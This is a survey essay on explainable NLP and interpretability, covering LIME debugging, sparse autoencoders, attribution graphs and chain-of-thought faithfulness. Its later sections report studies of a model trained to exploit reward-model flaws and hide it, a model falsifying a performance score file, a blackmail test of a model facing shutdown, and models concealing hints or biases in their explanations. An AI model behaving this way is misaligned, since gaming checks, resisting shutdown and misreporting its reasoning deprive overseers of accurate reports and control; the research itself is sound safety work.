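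The setting may also affect how carefully people check. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. These participants clicked on sources 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent in the online experiment. It is hard to know which figure is closer to ordinary use, since people may check more when a researcher is watching and less when doing paid tasks at home.

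Another objection is that the explanations may have been unfaithful. Bansal and colleagues did not show that LIME's highlights reflected how their classifier worked, and their LSAT arguments came from people who were not describing the model. Their results therefore can't show that faithful explanations are useless. In the StarCraft experiment from DARPA's programme, correct explanations of planted faults did help people choose when to use the AI helper.

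But faithfulness alone won't help people who can't recognise it. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw answers separately rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with faithful ones. A faithful explanation can also make a wrong output look reasonable. If a hiring program rejects a good candidate because she lacks a qualification the job doesn't need, a recruiter who doesn't know the job may find that reason convincing.

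### Do explanations help when they make checking cheap?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but anyone can follow a suggested path and see whether it crosses a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that such explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but made little difference when people could easily solve it themselves.

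The best evidence from text for this argument is an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students, 20 in each condition, ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. "Errors corrected" in the table means a student rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Students' accuracy |
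|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they scored above the 60 percent they would have got by accepting every answer. The verification argument would explain this well, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and may notice where it goes wrong.

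Restating a difficult English passage may have helped the students simply by making the question clearer. Cohen and colleagues recruited them from university mailing lists, paid them in Israeli shekels and did not test their English. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show that students and the model together did better than students alone. The paper also reports an identical test statistic for accuracy and for errors corrected, so one of the two may be a misprint. In a study with five times as many people per condition, Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations of LSAT answers, although those explanations were written by people and were at most two sentences long. The new result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

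Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out which picture completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A verbal account of shapes may be harder to check than the picture itself, but the AI's answers to the puzzles and the LSAT questions also came from different models, so the type of task may not explain the different results.

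Even when people can check a system's answer, many don't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the system's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0 percent of the time, against 24.2 percent for those who had sources but ignored them. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. These conditions were favourable because all the sources were real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist.

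*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with evidence. Crowd workers checked factual claims using retrieved passages, a language model's explanation, or both. Workers were faster with explanations than with passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. They may have saved some of that time by checking less. Showing workers arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the passages did.

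So the verification argument holds up in part, because people do better when they can check an answer and actually do so. But this supports giving people evidence more than it supports explainable NLP. A link to a population table helps someone check a claim about Brazil whether or not the model used that table, and an argument on an LSAT question can be sound even if it has nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Verification also doesn't help when nobody can check the outcome yet, as when a recruiter has to judge whether an applicant will be good at the job.

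### Do experts do better than lay users?

Nearly all of these results come from people without expertise in the task. Kim et al. and Bansal et al. recruited members of the public online, and Cohen et al. recruited students. The evidence that explanations make people accept more answers, including wrong ones, is therefore strongest for lay users, though the size of the effect varies widely between tasks.

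Palod and colleagues' results suggest that whether an explanation helps may depend on how well a person knows the subject. Participants who said they knew the answer to a question judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 61.5 to 79.2 percent of the time with one. Those who said they could not solve it scored 46.7 percent without an explanation and 51.2 to 58.9 percent with one. The questions were so hard that few participants can have known the answers, so the figures for the first group probably rest on a small number of judgements. People who claim to know an answer are also not necessarily experts.

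Knowledge of AI, a different kind of expertise, doesn't reliably prevent unwarranted trust. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants with a lot of technical knowledge firmly rejected that idea. However, Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without good reason, despite some understanding of the mathematics.

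There is much less evidence about how doctors, lawyers or recruiters use explanations of text models in their own work. They know more than crowd workers about what a good reason looks like, so they may catch more errors. But they are short of time, and an interface can influence them too. Jacovi and colleagues mention a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

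## Do explanations help people find and correct a model's errors?

An editor can ignore a label she distrusts, but the developer has to fix the model that produced it. Explanations could help the developer do this in a loop: she explains a sample of outputs, looks for a spurious cue, changes the model, and tests whether the error is gone and whether anything else has broken. If the explanations keep highlighting "food", for example, she could delete the word from the training reviews or add more complaints that mention food, and then retrain. In a readable model, she could instead set the word's weight to zero.

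Each step can fail. An unfaithful explanation would lead her to the wrong word. A faithful one only helps if she recognises that the cue is spurious, and her fix may still leave the model relying on something just as bad.

### The newsgroup experiment

The best-known demonstration of this loop is in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. The messages, from a 1990s collection called 20 Newsgroups, have headers like those of e-mails. The classifier correctly labeled 94.0 percent of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group.

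To test how well the classifier would do elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second classifier on the messages after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Training messages | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

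Guessing would give 50 percent on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion. A developer who saw only the newsgroup scores would have chosen it anyway.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts, to choose between the two classifiers. Each worker saw explanations of six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. Workers generally picked the better classifier. They did best with LIME when a program chose the messages so that their explanations covered as many important words as possible.

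In the next experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Each saw ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers revised each of those, and five more revised each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose on average with every round, although the workers had never seen those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes, so three people could produce a better classifier in about 11 minutes of work.

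This is good evidence that people without technical training can find and correct a model's errors, but this fault was easy to find and fix. "Posting" is in 22 percent of messages, so someone who explains ten messages chosen at random has about a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A developer can strip headers from e-mails with a few lines of code. The researchers compared two ways of selecting the messages, but they had no group of workers try to repair the classifier without explanations, for example by using a list of the words most typical of each newsgroup.

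Removing the headers did not solve the whole problem either, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters, which are harder to recognise as spurious. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* applies LIME to a classifier for newsgroups about electronics and cryptography. For one message, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible. But David Sternlight was a frequent poster on cryptography, and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words were probably the kind of cue that Ribeiro and colleagues had warned about.

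### What human-guided debugging had achieved by 2021

In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) identified 15 studies that used explanations both to expose faults in text models and to fix them. Thirteen included text classification, such as sorting e-mails or detecting spam. Five used the 20 Newsgroups collection, all 15 used English, and only two tested pre-trained language models such as BERT. Four used a program to simulate the human feedback.

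Some studies changed the model's parameters directly. In one, if a person said that a word supported a class, the program raised the word's weight for that class by 20 percent and lowered it by 20 percent for the other class. This takes no retraining, but it requires a model whose parameters people can interpret, and nobody has shown that 20 percent is the right amount. Other studies changed the training data by correcting labels, deleting words or adding examples, which works with any model.

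A third group changed the training process. In the 2020 study FIND, for example, people looked at word clouds for the features a neural network had learned. The researchers switched off the features people judged irrelevant, then retrained the network with the rest. FIND worked better on a prominent fault, gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on a subtle one, the mismatch between reviews of different types of product.

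Most of the studies improved their models, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a criticism that the faults were often too obvious to be realistic. In one study, feedback brought only minor gains when the model was already reasonably good. People also tend to correct only the few features that surprise them most, and people without training are bad at setting weights. Corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the model worse.

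It is also easier to remove a feature from a model than to add one. The crowd workers only had to delete words. To fix how the restaurant model handles "not bad", a person has to add a missing feature, which an explanation can't highlight because the model doesn't have it.

The survey found no wide use of these methods outside research, probably because they are hard to set up there. It suggests that developers or subject experts should usually give the feedback, since explanations of a faulty model can make users trust it less. In one experiment, giving feedback lowered people's trust whether or not the system improved afterwards.

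### Can an explanation expose a cue that nobody suspects?

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test for it directly. Explanations would be more valuable if they alerted her to cues she had never considered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do so for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

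The researchers trained models on pictures with an added cue for one class: a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then put more than 85 percent of those pictures in the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure was below 10 percent.

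When the researchers knew the cue and generated explanations for pictures that contained it, attribution scores picked out the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur. When they used only pictures without the cue, the explanations did not reliably distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones. Attribution scores also gave false positives, highlighting a cue that the model did not use.

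Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the fault unless they had been told about possible cues. Even then, only one kind helped, and only when the cues were visible. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so it works only for people who already know what to look for.

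An earlier result from Ribeiro and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. But the students could see the snow in the pictures, the examples included a wolf labelled as a husky and a husky labelled as a wolf, and nearly half of the students had already guessed the answer. The researchers had also made the classifier bad on purpose.

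Together, the two experiments suggest that explanations help most when the cue is visible, appears in the examples people look at, and is one they can recognise as irrelevant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this problem, is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some kinds may be effective for unknown cues. But even if a score can separate a faulty model's explanations from a normal model's, a person looking at them may not notice the difference.

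None of these results comes from text. Cues that are words may be easier to find than blur, since a reader can see them. But text also has cues that highlighting words can't show, such as the length of a review, which affected the film-review model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Rare cues are also hard to find. If one text in 100 contains a cue, a developer has to generate explanations for about 300 random texts to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once, and she could still fail to notice it.

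### Reading the network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability might avoid this search by showing what a network computes between input and output. The obstacle is that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. It works like this:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. This gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, h, for each token.
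2. Train the autoencoder to convert h into a much longer list of feature values, f, most of them zero, and to rebuild h from that list.
3. For each feature, read the texts where its value is highest and give it a name.
4. Change the feature's value inside the language model and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

In the standard version, f = ReLU(Ah + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the reconstruction is ĥ = Df + c. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this total small:

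‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises large feature values. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has three features, which point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild h from 1.2 units of the first and 1.6 of the second, for a total of 2.8, or from 2 units of the third alone, which has the smaller penalty. If the third feature is active mainly on phrases such as "not bad" and "could be worse", a researcher might name it "faint praise", although neither of the two numbers in h meant anything in particular.

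As a side effect, the penalty rewards the autoencoder for reporting 1.9 instead of 2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposes a design that reduces such distortions. Training a full set of autoencoders for one model is also so expensive that it limits research outside industry, according to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, therefore released a set for its Gemma 2 models. The paper calls the features "seemingly interpretable", and this caution is justified because the features' names are the researchers' guesses.

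Attribution graphs link such features into a chain for one prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, introduced them in two papers in March 2025 (summarised in Willison, 2025). The researchers build a copy of the model in which readable features replace some of the original components. They run the prompt through it, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weak links. Then they test the graph by changing features in the original model.

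In one published example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Attribution scores could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that Texas was an intermediate step.

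The method often fails to give such a clear account. Anthropic's researchers estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes. Developers can't choose which outputs go wrong, so the share of a model's errors that the graphs explain would be a more useful figure.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which one team planted a fault in a language model and four other teams tried to find it without knowing how the model had been trained.

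The fault concerned reward models, which predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Companies use the predicted ratings to train the chatbot. The first team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the remaining five, which suggests it had learned to produce whatever reward models were said to favour. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this behaviour.

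The auditors first investigated the model freely. The first team then gave them one example of the odd behaviour and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four auditing teams succeeded. They talked to the model, asked it to rate its own character, wrote the start of its answers to draw out more information, searched its training data, and examined sparse autoencoder features. The breakthrough was finding the small set of training documents that described the 52 mistakes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

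The fastest success used interpretability. One researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looking through the features it activated. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

The autoencoder did better in another case, where an auditor starts from a strange recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search for similar training texts finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward models' mistakes, and switching them on and off showed that they partly caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that its work does not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. It also warns against comparing the teams' results too closely, because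 there were only four teams and real faults may not come from a small set of documents.

The game tested only whether people could find a problem, since nobody had to repair the model. Unlike the players, auditors of a real model don't know in advance that there is something to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model and its training data so that others could test auditing methods on it.

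### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools?

In the same month as the auditing game, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported mostly negative results for sparse autoencoder features on a practical task: detecting prompts from users who intended harm, including prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier like the restaurant model, except that its inputs are the network's activations instead of word counts.

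The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of disguise that were absent from its training data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information useful for the task. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

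Smith and colleagues' one positive result concerned debugging. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the autoencoder's features quickly revealed differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A classifier could have used these differences just as the newsgroup classifier used "Posting", so they removed them before the comparison. They think they could probably have found the same differences without the autoencoder, given more time.

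*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports that suspicion. Autoencoder features at first looked promising for finding spurious cues and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The paper also points out that the earlier successful studies each examined a single example in detail, and that some used weak alternatives for comparison. One of these studies comes close to using explanations to both find and correct a model's errors. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues looked through the features that a classifier used to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, and switched off those that concerned gender, which reduced the classifier's bias.

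In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. It recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but the result suggests that an autoencoder's features shouldn't be treated as a complete list. If a developer finds no feature for "women's" in a hiring model, the model may still be using the word.

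### The "global workspace" paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the activations of the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J. The scores for every token in the vocabulary are then

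softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W converts final activations into token scores, norm rescales them, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top entries are the words that this pattern of activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later, even if they never appear in its current answer.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" ranked high in the lens, the paper's interpretability method. Someone reading the log could have caught the edit, so the lens mainly added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake.

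The lens added more in a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an e-mail assistant, would blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did so in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed the activity linked to such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Counting the original outputs could not have revealed this tendency. In most runs, the altered model still refused on ethical grounds.

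The researchers also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. "Reward" or "bias" appeared consistently among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers, even when the question was simple arithmetic, and never did so for a normal model. But they already knew the fault, so they knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick out "reward" from a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "bot". As in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, confirming a known fault is easier than discovering one.

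The lens also misses some of what a model does. In one experiment, researchers replaced the activity for "Spanish" with that for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also classified the sentiment of a text about as well after they removed the activity that the lens detects. If a restaurant classifier relied on "food" in this automatic way, the lens might show nothing unusual.

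The method is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters. His replication is more reassuring than further results from Anthropic would be, because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations.

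### Does finding the cause show where to make the repair?

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the part of a network that stores a false fact is not necessarily the best part for a developer to edit to correct it.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a language model. Researchers give the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring a layer makes the model predict "Seattle" again, they conclude that the layer carries the fact.

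Hase and colleagues changed facts stored in a model by editing different layers, and tested whether the edits worked better where causal tracing had located the fact. They could replace a fact by editing weights far from that location, and the tracing results didn't help identify the best layer to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

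This makes sense because information passes through many layers on its way to the output, so a change at any of several points can alter the result.

This finding concerns only one method of locating facts, so it doesn't show that every kind of diagnosis is useless for repair. Marks and colleagues did reduce bias by switching off the features they had identified. The 2026 workspace research also led to a new training method, in which researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in the tasks themselves, and removing the activity that this training had added largely reversed the improvement. But Anthropic's summary doesn't compare this method with training the model directly to behave honestly.

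### Is this better than testing and retraining?

The obvious alternative to using explanations is to test the model on different data and retrain it on examples like the ones it gets wrong. In the newsgroup experiment, testing the classifier on web pages was enough to show that it was hardly better than guessing. The explanations also showed people why it did so badly, and therefore what to delete.

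Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether labelling more texts would have repaired the classifier faster than deleting words. The crowd workers spent about 11 minutes on each repaired classifier. In that time they could have labelled about 38 new texts, if each took the roughly 17 seconds that participants needed to judge a review in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The real number would be lower, because web pages take longer to read than reviews. A few dozen labels might have helped less than deleting 200 misleading words.

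Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe two studies that compared debugging with plain labelling. One gave people equal time for each, and the other measured how long each took to reach the same improvement. None of the 15 studies counted the full cost of computing the explanations, collecting feedback and retraining the model. Those costs hardly matter for a small classifier, but for a large language model, computing the explanations and retraining could cost far more than people's time.

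Researchers who study network internals have only recently started to compare their methods with standard ones. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that relatively few studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods, and that most relied on indirect measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The existing comparisons mostly test how well a method finds or detects something. They don't show whether a developer who understands the cause of an error fixes it better than one who simply collects more examples.

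A fair experiment would give two groups of developers the same faulty language model, training data and budget, but give only one group explanations or access to the model's internals. Each group would repair the model, and independent testers would check whether the original fault was gone, whether related faults remained, and whether the model had become worse at anything else. The public copy of the auditing-game model would be a convenient place to start, although a fault that nobody had planted would be a better test.

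## Can a language model explain itself?

Most chatbot users can't run deletion tests or inspect a network's internals, but they can ask the chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary sentences. If these free-text explanations were reliable, people would rarely need the other methods.

### Why free-text explanations looked like a solution

*Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) recommends free-text explanations mainly because anyone can read them, while a table of Shapley values takes some training to interpret. One of its examples is a question about where a man getting ready for a long hike put his food. The answer is "backpack", and the explanation is that people use backpacks to carry food and supplies. Highlighting words in the question couldn't provide this explanation, because the question doesn't contain that fact.

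A sentence can also describe how words combine, such as "not" reversing "bad", which a single score per word can't express. It can describe a whole line of reasoning too.

Asking a model to explain its own answer also takes little compute. To write a 100-token explanation of a 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt, the model processes about 800 tokens. Testing how the answer depends on each word of the prompt, by deleting one word at a time, requires processing about 350,000.

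A language model's explanation of its answer doesn't necessarily reveal how the model reached it, although Gurrapu and colleagues suggest that it does. The model learns to explain itself from texts in which people give reasons, so it learns which reasons suit which answers. Ordinary training never compares an explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a clear difference between how the model computed the answer and how it explained it. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave a good account of the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the lookup.

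### Explaining before or after the answer

An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. The model may still describe the cause correctly, but it could write an equally fluent explanation for an answer it had picked at random.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and reads its own earlier words as it writes the next ones, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model first works out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. If the model uses the 13 it has just written, that step is part of how it reached the answer.

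*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, and points out that it is already in words, so nobody has to decode it. Chains of thought also earned trust because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, models that write out their steps get more questions right, and the steps look like real reasoning.

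A step can come before the answer without contributing to it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained √144 = 12 with the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted the step, the model still answered 12. It had probably memorised the fact, or could work it out in several ways at once. In other cases, a model corrects a mistake without saying so. It might give a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then use the correct length of 13 cm in the sum and get 30 cm. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, so the model must have used something it did not write down.

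Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Its steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, which is not a justification for a conclusion the model reached in some other way.
- It includes every critical cause of the answer.
- It follows proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last condition is debatable. If a model reasons badly, a faithful explanation should show that bad reasoning, and Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required. Most experiments have tested the condition that an explanation include every cause, because researchers can do this by adding a cause themselves.

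### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different option at random, add a hint in its favour, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
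4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

If the hint changes 300 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 75 of the 300, the mention rate is 25 percent. The other 700 questions don't count, since an explanation need not mention a hint that did not affect the answer. A model's answers can also change by chance, so Zaman and Srivastava had their models choose the most probable token at every step, which removes most of that randomness.

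The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks when the bias favoured wrong answers. The models wrote detailed arguments for those answers and never mentioned the pattern.

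Both models predate reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025, and Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In a different study, James Chua and Owain Evans got 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Reasoning training therefore seems to help, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the hints and on what counts as acknowledging them.

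Newer measurements vary even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters are public). In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the final answer shown to the user did not. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models acknowledged the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, but the 1,908 include trials in which the hint may have had no effect.

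| Models | Cases counted | Share that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's study) | Answers changed by the hint | About 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Anthropic's study) | The same | About 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chua and Evans) | The same | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chua and Evans) | The same | 7% |
| Three small open models (Zaman and Srivastava) | The same | 20% at most |
| Open-weight reasoning models (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*) | Answers influenced by the hint | 87.8% in the reasoning, 32.8% in the final answer |
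| Models with no special instructions (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*) | All trials | 20.7% |

The 87.8 percent figure, an apparent large improvement, comes from keyword matching. A model that wrote "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose B would count as having mentioned the hint, even though it denied being influenced. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava had another language model judge each chain of thought instead of matching keywords. Its judgments agreed with their own in 80 percent of the cases they checked.

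The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is more informative, because both are searched for the same keywords. Someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint, even when the model mentioned it a few paragraphs earlier.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also asked models afterwards whether they had noticed the hint, and they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. The hint was presumably still in the conversation and the models only had to find it there, so this is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. Telling models that someone was monitoring them made no significant difference. Models explicitly instructed to report hints did so every time. But if a model reports every hint, including those it ignored, readers can't tell which ones affected its answer.

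Mention rates also don't show how often hints change a model's answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured this for 12 reasoning models. The average ranged from 20.2 percent of answers for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. If both models mentioned half of the hints that changed their answers, unmentioned hints would still change about 10 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 22 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's.

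### Biases that nobody planted

A job applicant wants to know whether the model used her gender or her name, and no researcher has put a hint in her CV. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the idea behind the hint test to such cases. They had seven language models decide whom to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. Their program works like this:

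1. Another language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. For each factor, the program writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the program keeps the pairs with different decisions.
4. A statistical test checks whether those decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain. The threshold is stricter when there are more factors to test.
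5. The program discards the factor if the model cites it in more than 30 percent of those pairs.

A model's decisions can depend on factors that rarely appear in its explanations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, or about 92 more approvals over 2,500 applications. Given two versions of an application with identical finances, the model rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

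All seven models had at least one such hidden factor, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every hidden gender effect favoured women, the opposite of Amazon's tool, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The program also found factors that people might not have thought to check. Two models favoured formally written loan applications, and one favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

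Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest hidden factors, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent of the seven models. When it read an application from someone named Shanice, it wrote that she was probably from an underrepresented minority. But of the 30 factors that were hidden in the other models, only 10 were not counted as hidden in Grok because it mentioned them. Another 17 had no significant effect on its decisions. The program also counts a factor as mentioned if the model dismisses it, as Grok did when it wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. The method would therefore miss a false explanation in which a model dismisses a factor but still uses it.

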